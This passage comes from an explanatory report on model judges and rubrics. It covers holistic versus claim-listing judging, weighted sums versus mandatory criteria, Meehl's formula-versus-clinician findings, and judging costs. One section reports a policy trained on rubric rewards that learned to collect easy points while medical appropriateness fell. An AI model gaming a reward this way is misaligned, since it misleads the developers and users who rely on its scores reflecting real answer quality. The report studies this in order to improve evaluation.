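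Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and gave the judges two answers to each question. ASQA has questions that can be read in several ways, each with its own answer. The table shows how often three judges chose the right label on ASQA, and how many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) Opus 4.6 used per request.

| What the judge listed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Tokens, Opus 4.6 |
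|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 570 |
| Nothing (holistic) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 493 |
| Claims in the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 631 |
| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 852 |

Holistic judging beat checking the answer's claims by 7.25 to 15.5 points across four judges, including Sonnet 4.6, and used fewer tokens. Half the ASQA answers were complete, so a judge that called every answer "supported" would have scored 50%. GPT-4.1 scored only slightly higher when it listed the answer's claims, because it recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers.

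One question asked when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gave 28 July 1923 and added that work on the arch began in 1928, but the answer gave only the 1923 date. When Opus 4.6 checked the answer's claims, it labeled the answer "supported" because the reference confirmed its only claim. It gave the intended label, "partially supported", under both the holistic design and the design that listed the reference's claims.

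Telling the judge to look for omissions didn't solve this. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Zhang tried a prompt that asked for completeness as well as accuracy, and Opus still scored 78%, compared with 88% to 94% for three holistic prompts. Listing the reference's claims fixed the problem. It beat holistic judging by 12.5 to 21.25 points and used 28% to 29% more tokens. Listing both sets of claims used even more tokens and was less accurate than listing the reference's claims alone.

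On QAMPARI, where the right answer is a list of items, holistic judging was at least 99% accurate. Listing the reference's claims matched that accuracy but used 63% to 69% more tokens. Listing the answer's claims did worse for every judge.

On TruthfulQA, by contrast, checking the answer's claims was at least as accurate as holistic judging for all four judges, although the difference was statistically clear for only two. It was also slightly cheaper. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, so the error is in what the answer says.

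A rubric that lists what a good answer should contain resembles the list of reference claims, which helps explain why question-specific rubrics helped on most of the law exams in the previous section. Such a rubric also has the opposite weakness, because a judge that only checks whether the answer covers certain points has no step for catching a false claim about something else.

### When does an omission count?

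Zhang made the labels mechanically. The complete answers were exact copies of the reference, and the incomplete ones in ASQA and QAMPARI contained half of the benchmark's listed answers. Listing the reference's claims is almost exactly the test needed to reproduce these labels, so the method's high accuracy doesn't show that it judges answers better in general.

Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand, using a looser standard. One question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The answer gave the correct date, 6 December 1865, but omitted the date Congress passed the amendment, which the reference included. The constructed label was "partially supported", but Zhang labelled the answer "supported". Zhang's labels differed from the constructed ones on nine answers, all from ASQA, which was enough to reverse the order of the designs.

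| What the judge listed | Correct out of 60, constructed labels | Correct out of 60, Zhang's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the answer | 48–53 | 54–55 |
| Nothing (holistic) | 50–55 | 52–53 |
| Claims in the reference | 55–59 | 50–52 |

The ranges cover three judges. Under Zhang's labels, checking the answer's claims beat holistic judging by only one or two answers per judge. One person supplied the labels and may have seen the judges' verdicts first, so the result is weak evidence about which design people would prefer. It does show that the ranking depends on whether an omission counts as a fault.

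A reader who asks for one date probably doesn't care about another, but a patient who asks about a drug may need to hear about a side effect they didn't mention. Before choosing what to split into parts, a developer has to decide whether an answer should include information the user didn't ask for.

### Judges that agree on the parts but not on the whole

Judges can agree on the strengths and weaknesses of two answers and still disagree about which answer is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges picked an overall winner and, in separate requests, decided which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

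The researchers set aside two judges whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. Pairs of the other 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of the separate qualities when they chose the same overall winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For two home-workout plans, the judges split 11 to 8 on which was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and all 18 who gave a steady verdict found the other more insightful.

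These percentages leave out verdicts that changed when the researchers swapped the answers, so they probably exclude many close calls. Agreement was much lower on some of the qualities that matter most. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which final answer was more correct and 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Differences in weighting therefore explain only some of the disagreement.

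### How minor points outweigh the main one

In the chest-pain example from the first section, reply A, which only urges emergency care and names the likely causes, scores 0.53. Reply B, which meets every criterion except the call for an ambulance, still scores higher, at 0.67.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests checking for this problem by calculating how much of the score an answer can keep if it fails the central requirement but meets all the others. Here it can keep 67%.

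The obvious repair is a larger weight. If the call for an ambulance is worth w points instead of 5, and the other criteria still add up to 10, then

score of A = (w + 3) / (w + 10)

score of B = 10 / (w + 10)

Reply A moves ahead once w is greater than 7. To guarantee that every reply with the call beats every reply without it, w has to be greater than 10, the total of all the other weights. HealthBench allows at most 10 points for one criterion, so on a long rubric no criterion can be that decisive. Weights also can't make two criteria decisive at once, because each would have to outweigh the other.

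Better weights can still improve a ranking. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) had a model choose the more important criterion in each pair and calculated weights from its choices. These weights predicted which of two answers people or benchmarks preferred up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights did. A rubric of 12 criteria needs 66 such comparisons. The paper also warns that the model may lack the information needed to rank medical criteria by importance.

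A criterion's actual influence on the total may also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when a judge gives graded scores, the gap between good and bad answers is wider on some criteria than on others. If a judge gives 0.9 or 0.1 on one criterion, depending on whether the answer meets it, but 0.6 or 0.4 on another, the first moves the total four times as much as the second, even with equal weights.

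### Required criteria

Another fix is to make some criteria compulsory. Decision theorists call a weighted sum compensatory because strength in one area offsets weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that under a non-compensatory rule, poor performance on a critical dimension limits the overall result.

*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives a score of 0 to any answer that fails a mandatory criterion. Otherwise,

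score = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g is the share of "good-to-have" criteria that the answer meets and i is the share of "ideal" ones. The argument is that a contract review that misses the liability clause leaves the client exposed however well it reads. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI search agents, also gives 0 for a missed critical criterion but otherwise averages only the non-critical ones.

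In the chest-pain example, suppose the call for an ambulance is mandatory, likely causes and follow-up advice are good to have, and the other two criteria are ideal. The same verdicts then produce these scores.

| Rule | Reply A (urges emergency care) | Reply B (omits it) |
|---|---|---|
| Original weighted sum | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Weighted sum with w = 11 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| *KWBench* | 0.58 | 0 |
| *Mind2Web 2* | 0.25 | 0 |

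The last three rules all put the replies in the right order, but a single wrongly failed mandatory criterion now reduces the whole score to 0. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the mandatory criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are independent, a perfect answer with four such criteria gets 0 about 19% of the time. The rule also gives the same score to an answer that narrowly fails and one that is useless.

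Some designs soften the rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows an answer to meet one essential criterion only partly, but gives 0 to an answer that fails one outright or meets two only partly. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, gives partial credit for critical criteria and limits how much an answer can lose on the others. Both depend on someone identifying the essential criteria correctly.

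### Pareto comparison

A Pareto comparison needs no weights. One answer beats another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Only reply A includes the advice to call an ambulance, but reply B includes three things that A lacks, so neither beats the other. This avoids an unjustified ranking, but it also doesn't show that A is the safer reply.

The method is less useful with longer rubrics because it can rank fewer pairs of answers. If two answers each had an even chance of meeting each criterion independently, one would meet every criterion the other met, and at least one more, 41% of the time on a rubric of 5 criteria but only 6% of the time on one of 12. The method could rank real answers more often, since a strong answer tends to meet many criteria, but it would still leave many pairs unranked on a benchmark with 12 criteria per question.

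Pareto comparison works better with a few broad scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) rates medical models on two such scores. "Coverage" is the score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on for many conversations, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a separate set of medical rubrics. They kept the wording of the criteria the same and changed how they turned the verdicts into a reward.

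| How the verdicts became a reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |

Grouping and the judge's overall score both beat the weighted sum on appropriateness and coverage, so they are better whichever measure matters more. The untrained model can't be ranked against the trained ones this way, because it was the most appropriate but covered the least. Appropriateness fell under every method, partly because the policy learned to collect easy points. Changing the weights made almost no difference.

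### Letting the judge weigh the verdicts

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, an earlier comparison by Gunjal and colleagues, training on the judge's overall score also produced the strongest models overall. This "implicit" version left the weighing to the judge, and its models' HealthBench scores were up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric. The researchers describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but "brittle", and leave the choice to developers.

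The gain came even though HealthBench itself uses a weighted sum, which might have favored training on one. Some of it may reflect GPT-4o-mini's biases, because Gunjal and colleagues used that model both to reward the models during training and to grade them afterwards. In the medical comparison above, different models did the rewarding and the grading, and the judge's overall score still beat the weighted sum. That advantage was much smaller in science, where neither the overall score nor grouping the original criteria recovered more than 3.2 points of appropriateness.

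Judge-made scores can also agree better with people when no training is involved. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's effort to build its own language model and compares four ways of using DeepSeek-V3 to choose the better answer in each pair. The figures show agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance.

| Method | Summaries | Other written content |
|---|---|---|
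| Choose without criteria | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Choose with criteria in view | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Rule on each criterion, then apply a formula | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Rule on each criterion, then choose overall | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Given the same verdicts on the criteria, the judge's overall choice agreed with people more than the formula's did on both tasks. Judging part by part helped a great deal with written content but made the judge worse at comparing summaries.

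Cao and colleagues found the opposite when they fitted the formula to data. They kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 qualities and used logistic regression to find the weights that best predicted the preferred answer in each dataset. Human raters, other models or a benchmark's answer key determined which answer was preferred. On held-out pairs, the formula was right 71.97% of the time on average, compared with 66.48% for the judges' overall choices, and it improved on all 21 judges. Without one dataset on which it did unusually well, the average gain was 3.99 percentage points.

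Cao and colleagues also gave four judges a rubric with the six most important qualities and compared their choices with those of a formula that used the same six. The formula was 1.8 to 2.8 points more accurate than the judge's own choices for three judges, and equally accurate for the fourth. The formula had some advantage, because the researchers had fitted its weights to thousands of labelled pairs, while the judges weren't told how much each quality mattered.

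Two differences may explain why the studies disagree. Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand, while Cao and colleagues learned theirs from the standard they wanted to match. The answers in Cao and colleagues' study also stayed the same, whereas a policy in training changes its answers in response to the formula. A formula seems to combine verdicts well when there are enough labels to fit it and the answers don't adapt to it. In three of the datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labelled pairs, so fitting a formula need not take many labels.

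### The general case for formulas

The strongest argument for formulas is older than language models. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians or statistical rules make better predictions from the same information. The studies that followed, which Recht (2025) reviews in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, overwhelmingly found that the rules did as well or better.

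One of Meehl's cases closely resembles a rubric with equal weights. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether a man had held a job, and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists. It needed only simple addition, but it was at least as accurate as either of them. For men classed as safe to release, his method was right about 86% of the time and the psychiatrists about 85% and 80%. For men classed as likely to violate parole, it was right about 51% of the time and the psychiatrists about 30% and 51%. His method also made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

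In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled such comparisons and found that formal rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Recht reports that the analysis covered 136 predictions. The rules were ahead by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two methods were about level in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%.

The weights often matter surprisingly little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed evidence that formulas with carefully fitted weights beat clinical intuition. He argued that formulas with cruder weights do too, and that equal weights, the simplest choice, are quite robust. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, which predicts whether a couple is happy from whether they have sex more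 often than they argue. The rule was right about 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones, though these are tiny samples.

Gunjal and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Models trained on rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for models trained on the full rubrics. Equal weights work well when an answer that meets one criterion tends to meet the others, but badly when one criterion should override the rest, as in the chest-pain example.

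*Reasoning under Uncertainty* (2013) summarizes research in which simple weighted sums, fitted to predict an expert's judgments, were usually more accurate than the expert. A likely reason is that the formula keeps the expert's general policy but drops the day-to-day inconsistency. Language models that judge without a rubric are also inconsistent, so a weighted sum fitted to their judgments may be more accurate than they are.

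Recht argues that the result follows almost automatically from how people measure success. Suppose 70 of 100 past law students with the same record did well, and the penalty for a prediction p is its squared distance from the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The average penalty for giving all of them the same prediction is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

which is lowest at p = 0.7, the past success rate. An expert who gives some of these students 0.9 and others 0.5 does better only if something outside the record reliably separates them. Once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average error on fixed data, a statistical rule is hard to beat.

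### What if no criterion covers the problem?

Meehl's best-known example concerns information outside the formula. Records show that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A person who knows about the leg will predict that he stays at home. The formula will still give 90%, because it doesn't account for broken legs.

Like the broken leg, a serious flaw in an answer can fall outside the criteria. Suppose a reply to the chest-pain question meets all five criteria but also suggests giving the father a neighbour's leftover heart tablets while he waits. It would still score 15/15. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a similar case by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical questions. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed the weighted-sum reward by only +0.3 points, because no criterion penalized it. Deleting the most important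 recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording the answer changed it.

The researchers then grouped the criteria and gave each group a "failure clause", a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. Under this version, the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points. A failure clause can cover a whole class of mistakes, but someone still has to think of the class beforehand.

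Meehl's finding supports using a formula to combine verdicts much more than it supports relying on a fixed list of criteria. His comparisons gave the expert and the formula the same information. In rubric-bound judging, the formula receives only the verdicts, while a holistic judge can use everything in the answer. Meehl also limited his claim to questions with a few possible outcomes, and Recht notes that Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. "Did this reply urge emergency care?" has only a few possible outcomes, while "Is anything wrong with this reply?" is closer to an open-ended question.

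Judging answers differs from predicting crime in two other ways. Burgess could find out which prisoners committed another crime, but we can check the quality of an answer only against the opinions of experts, who often disagree. Prediction rules assume that future cases resemble past ones, and Recht warns that the rules lose accuracy as the population changes. A policy in training changes far faster than the population of Illinois prisons did.

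None of this shows that a free judge will notice the broken leg. In a 1989 passage quoted by *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024), Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust wrote that clinicians usually failed to beat the formula even with additional information. People tend to see too many exceptions. Model judges may have the opposite problem, since those in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* usually kept their verdicts even when an edit changed what a claim asserted.

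Average accuracy may also be the wrong way to choose between a formula and a free judge. Suppose the formula misgrades 100 answers in 1,000, including 5 dangerous ones that it passes, while the free judge misgrades 120 but passes no dangerous ones. The formula is more accurate, but the free judge is the better choice if passing a dangerous answer is more than five times as bad as an ordinary mistake.

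Meehl's test for exceptions was to count how often experts were right when they claimed that a case was different. A developer can do the same by collecting the answers where a judge's overall verdict differs sharply from the formula's score and asking experts which was right. If the judge is usually wrong in these cases, the developer should use the formula's score.

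## Which way of judging is faster and cheaper?

Prussian officers turned to free umpiring partly because working through the tables took so long. Computers have removed most of that delay. A model judge costs less to run when it applies a whole rubric at once than when it takes each criterion separately, but the saving is often less than half. Either way, a verdict can cost under a cent. Paying for the time experts spend writing the criteria is usually the larger expense.

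### How many requests does a rubric need?

Judging one answer takes N × M requests if N judges rule on M criteria separately, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's software, but only N if each judge reads the whole rubric at once. With three judges and twelve criteria, that is 36 requests compared with 3.

Providers charge for tokens, not requests, so the bill doesn't grow twelvefold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured both methods in September 2026 on 5,003 verdicts about 1,021 texts, including essays, chatbot replies and dialogues. These are the figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens.

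| | Separate requests | One request per text |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,003 | 1,021 |
| Input tokens | 10.97 million ($8.23) | 3.70 million ($2.78) |
| Output tokens | 3.30 million ($12.36) | 2.33 million ($8.74) |
| Total cost | $20.59 | $11.52 |
| Cost per verdict | 0.41 cents | 0.23 cents |

Input fell by two thirds because the judge no longer reread the instructions and the text for every criterion. Output fell by only 29% because the judge still had to reason about each criterion and explain its verdict. As a result, separate judging cost 1.8 times as much, although it took 4.9 times as many requests. The cost ratio was also 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model.

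A rough formula shows when sharing a request saves the most. Let A be the cost of reading the instructions and the answer once, and R the cost of reasoning about one criterion and writing the verdict. Then

separate requests = M × (A + R)

one shared request = A + M × R

For a short answer, R makes up most of the cost, so the two methods cost about the same. If the judge reads a long document and gives a brief verdict, A makes up most of the cost, and separate judging costs nearly M times as much.

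Caching also narrows the cost gap, because providers charge less for text that repeats the opening of an earlier request. Without this discount, separate judging would have cost Luna's users 2.4 times as much as shared judging. The researchers' requests put the criterion before the answer, so usually only the fixed instructions qualified for the discount. A developer who put the answer first could probably save more.

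Judging each criterion separately need not take longer. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends its requests in parallel, up to the provider's limit, whereas a Kriegsspiel umpire had to do calculations one at a time.

A judge that gave only an overall score would write even less. The September study didn't test this, because its judges returned a verdict on every criterion under both methods. In Zhang's experiment, though, holistic judging usually used fewer tokens than listing claims.

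### What goes wrong when criteria share a request?

The main risk of judging criteria in a shared request is the interference between them described earlier. In the September study, Luna gave a different verdict on 24.3% of the criteria when they shared a request, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 22.6% and Gemini on 11.6%. Much of this was noise, because repeating an identical shared request also changed 7% to 14% of the verdicts. On the texts that the researchers judged again, switching to a shared request changed more verdicts than noise alone did, by 3.5 (Gemini) to 10.3 (DeepSeek) percentage points.

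Verdicts from shared requests weren't clearly worse. Across three judges and nine sets of texts, the two methods differed significantly in accuracy in four of the 27 cases. Sharing a request raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on learners' essays by about 6 points each. It lowered Luna's by 5.3 points on answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 points on assistant replies. The runs were eight days apart, so updates to the models may explain some of these differences.

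A failed request also loses more verdicts when it covers several criteria. Nine of DeepSeek's separate requests failed and lost nine verdicts, while five of its shared requests failed and lost 24. Shared requests make rubrics more expensive to revise, too. A developer who rewords one criterion has to pay to run the whole list again, because the new wording could affect the other verdicts.

### Can a smaller kind of judge do the work?

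The same study tested two "decision models", Jev from the company TypeSafe and Decider, an open model from Perplexity. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Jev and Decider both read all the criteria for a text in one request. The study compared them with three of the faster, lower-priced language models, using human judgments as the standard.

| Judge | Cost, separate requests | Cost, shared requests | Time, separate requests | Time, shared requests |
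|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | – | $0.06 | – | 29 seconds |
| Decider | – | $0.06 | – | 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 105 minutes | 167 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 16 minutes | 21 minutes |

The times don't show which method is faster, because the researchers ran more separate requests at once than shared ones. But the decision models were much faster than the language models. With shared requests, which every judge handled eight at a time, the language models took 28 to 350 times as long as Jev.

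The decision models lost little accuracy in exchange. Each row below covers 27 comparisons, one for each language model on each set of texts.

| Decision model | Language models' method | Decision model better | Language model better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Separate | 4 | 4 | 19 |
| Jev | Shared | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| Decider | Separate | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Decider | Shared | 8 | 6 | 13 |

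Of the 19 comparisons in which Jev and separate requests did not differ significantly, only 8 showed that the gap was within 5 points. The gap could be larger in the other 11. Jev did best on yes-or-no criteria. On chemistry answers, it was right on 81.0% of the criteria, compared with 76.1% to 79.2% for the language models judging separately. On learners' essays, which have five levels per criterion, it matched the human label only 13.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for Gemini and 47.1% for the Decider.

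### Why it matters that the judges shared their mistakes

The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes on each of the seven sets with graded scales. When the language models judged the same criteria in separate requests, 96% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. With shared requests, 97% repeated it. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, 87% of verdicts from separate requests repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%.

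Replacing a language model with Jev therefore loses less than one might expect, since the language model would have made most of the same confident mistakes. But agreement between the two is poor evidence that either is right. Higher-priced models from the same three companies didn't help much. They repeated 95% of Jev's confident mistakes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 984 times as much as Jev.

Shared mistakes also limit how much accuracy a developer can gain from a cascade, where a cheap judge rules first and passes its uncertain cases to an expensive one. The cascade can beat the expensive judge only on cases the cheap judge keeps. Suppose the cheap judge keeps 700 of 1,000 cases. If it is right on 20 that the expensive judge would have gotten wrong, and wrong on 15 that the expensive judge would have gotten right, the cascade gets 5 more verdicts right than the expensive judge would have alone,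 a gain of half a percentage point. When two judges make the same mistakes, there are few cases of either kind, so the cascade can gain little.

In the study, no cascade that combined Jev with the lower-priced models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off. The cascades were better at saving money. Those that started with Jev could match the best language model for less than half its cost on seven of the nine sets with separate requests, and on four with shared requests.

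Some of these mistakes may be defensible. Where several people had rated each text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on cases the raters disagreed about.

### What does it cost to write the criteria?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert-written rubrics prohibitive. They report that physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Applying the criteria is cheap by comparison. At the rates in the September study's HealthBench sample, judging one answer to every conversation, with a separate request for each criterion, would cost about $27 with Luna and $187 with Gemini.

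*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost for writing rubrics. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours on rubrics for notes that an AI system had written about medical appointments. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a model judge using it consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite, and just over half passed. Each accepted rubric took an average of 17.7 minutes, including time spent on rejected ones, or $29.50 at $100 an hour. At that rate, HealthBench's 5,000 rubrics would cost about $150,000. The true figure may well be higher, because HealthBench's rubrics average nearly ten criteria each, while the clinicians' rubrics had a median of five.

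Longer tasks need far more work. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting spent 10 to 20 hours on each of 80 tasks, inventing the task, writing 15 to 60 criteria and marking three answers. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of the criteria. Running the finished benchmark cost $12 with OpenAI's o3.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, uses rubrics that are expensive both to write and to apply. Each rubric is a tree that divides a paper's main results into ever smaller requirements. The judge marks only the smallest ones as passed or failed, and weighted averages of those marks give the overall score. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, from 69 for the simplest paper to 1,963 for the largest. Each tree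 took many tens of hours to write, with help from an author of the paper being reproduced.

Grading one attempt cost about $66 with o3-mini, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert working 12 hours. With an average of 416 items per paper, that is about 16 cents per verdict, roughly 40 times the cost of Gemini's separate verdicts in the September study. For each item, the judge had to read the paper again, along with files from the attempt. It used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens per paper, so reading accounted for most of the cost.

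Starace and colleagues also tried merging everything below the third level of a tree and had the judge score each merged branch from 0 to 1. On one attempt at one paper, this cut the grading cost to a tenth and barely changed the total score. They call the result preliminary and report that the method sometimes worked badly. It still suggests that freer judging saves the most money on long pieces of work.

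### When does a rubric repay its cost?

A rubric repays its cost when it replaces enough human judgments. The lawyers discussed earlier took a median of 1.92 minutes to choose between two answers, which comes to $3.20 at $100 an hour. A model judge can apply a five-item rubric for about 2 cents. If a clinician took as long as the lawyers did, a $29.50 rubric would pay for itself at the tenth judgment, because

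29.50 / (3.20 − 0.02) ≈ 9.3

Someone choosing between two drafts is better off asking an expert. But Shah and colleagues used each rubric on 70 notes, ten from each of seven versions of their system, which brought the cost of writing a rubric down to 42 cents a note.

Pairwise comparison becomes expensive as the number of versions grows. Seven versions require 21 comparisons per case if each is compared with every other, but only seven scores. An eighth version adds seven comparisons or one score. A developer who only wants to know whether the new version beats the last one needs just one comparison per case.

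A rubric can't be reused indefinitely, because it becomes less informative as systems improve, and someone then has to write harder criteria. In Shah and colleagues' study, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the scores were perfect in each of the last three versions.

Writing criteria that fit many questions is one way to spread the cost. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and reduced them to 29 general ones, with experts checking the groups. A model then picks the ones that suit each new question. Training on these criteria gave results competitive with training on the physicians' original criteria, and the general criteria also work for questions no physician has seen.

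A model can also write the rubric. Shah and colleagues used o3 to write rubrics for about 2 cents each. For the first four versions of their system, the note rankings from o3's rubrics matched those from clinicians' rubrics less closely than the clinicians' matched each other. For the last three versions, they matched about as closely or slightly more so, partly because the clinicians' own rankings matched each other less once most of the notes were good. The company that makes the system paid for the study and employs several of the researchers, so the results need an independent check.

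Even with these savings, judging with a rubric isn't cheaper than judging without one, because a model without a rubric needs no criteria and usually writes less. For a developer who already trusts that model, a rubric is worth its cost only if it produces better verdicts.

### How much of the Prussian argument survives?

Prussian officers could buy the tables ready-made, so their complaint was about the time it took to apply them to every fight. With model judges, the rules are slow to write but quick to apply. Free judging therefore mostly saves time for the experts who would have written the rubric, and it saves the most when the rubric would be used only once.

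The cost of applying a rubric still matters in training. If a policy writes 16 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and each answer is judged on ten criteria, the judge must give 1.6 million verdicts. At the September study's average rates, Gemini would cost about $6,600 with separate requests and $3,700 with shared ones. Luna would cost about $590 even with separate requests, and Jev about $20. Switching from Gemini to either cheaper judge would therefore save more than sharing requests, provided that the cheaper judge is good enough for the task.

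## How skilled must a judge be to do without a rubric?

A model judge can do without a rubric when it can work out on its own what a good answer must contain. Prussian officers thought free umpiring suited the General Staff and rules suited the regiments. Experiments on model judges partly support this view, since stronger judges tend to gain less from a rubric. But even strong judges have gained a great deal from rubrics that specified what people wanted from an answer. Writing and applying rules also takes more skill than the officers assumed.

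### Can any model apply a rubric?

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models apply human-written criteria. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each pairing one yes-or-no criterion with either a research report (about 7,100 tokens on average) or the full record of a coding agent's work (about 49,400). Two groups of people labelled every item separately, and the researchers settled the disagreements.

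The scores below give equal weight to passing criteria that the work meets and failing those it doesn't. Guessing would score 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
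| Human labellers | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated because the final labels came from the same people's work. On research reports, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored within 7 points of the best judge. On coding records it was 18 points behind, probably because a judge may have to check every step of a long record to rule on one criterion. So the idea that anyone can follow rules holds much better for short documents than for long ones.

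The researchers had also removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that called for subjective preferences. Rubrics in ordinary use will contain some such criteria, so the scores are probably a little too high.

Some mistakes came from judges using discretion where the criterion allowed none. One criterion required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini passed an agent that had skipped this step, on the grounds that the agent had just created the file and already had its contents. A human supervisor might well have agreed. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake on coding records, treating optional steps as required, but it was lenient on research reports, so a judge's strictness in one field evidently doesn't reliably predict its strictness in another.

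### Wording, batching and voting

Peng and colleagues also gave six judges stricter instructions to pass a criterion only if the work met it explicitly and completely. These are the changes in their scores on coding records, with the strongest judge first.

| Judge | Change with strict wording |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 |
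| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 |

The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. Kimi's loss of 9.2 points doesn't fit that conclusion well, and neither does DeepSeek's loss of 8.1 points under a more flexible prompt. More strikingly, strict wording hurt the three stronger judges and helped the three weaker ones. Advocates of free Kriegsspiel would have expected much the same, since they trusted experienced umpires to judge without detailed rules.

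The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. The test used a fifth of the benchmark, which probably included only about 30 coding criteria that the work failed to meet, so a few changed verdicts could move a score by several points. The pattern also didn't appear on research reports.

Even a skilled judge could lose accuracy from batching, which means ruling on several criteria in one request. With four research criteria per request, scores changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding, Kimi lost 20 points with two criteria per request and 31.3 with four, which would take its score of 84.3 close to guessing. The interference between criteria described earlier seems to become much worse when the judge has to search a long record for evidence on each one.

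Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. Five votes added at most 1.1 points on research reports and 4.3 on coding records. Voting only corrects mistakes that a judge makes less than half the time. If a judge is right 80% of the time on some criterion, a majority of three votes is right

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the same calculation gives about 22%, so voting makes it worse. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and with nine votes its overall score fell by 3.6 points.

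### Do better judges gain less from a rubric?

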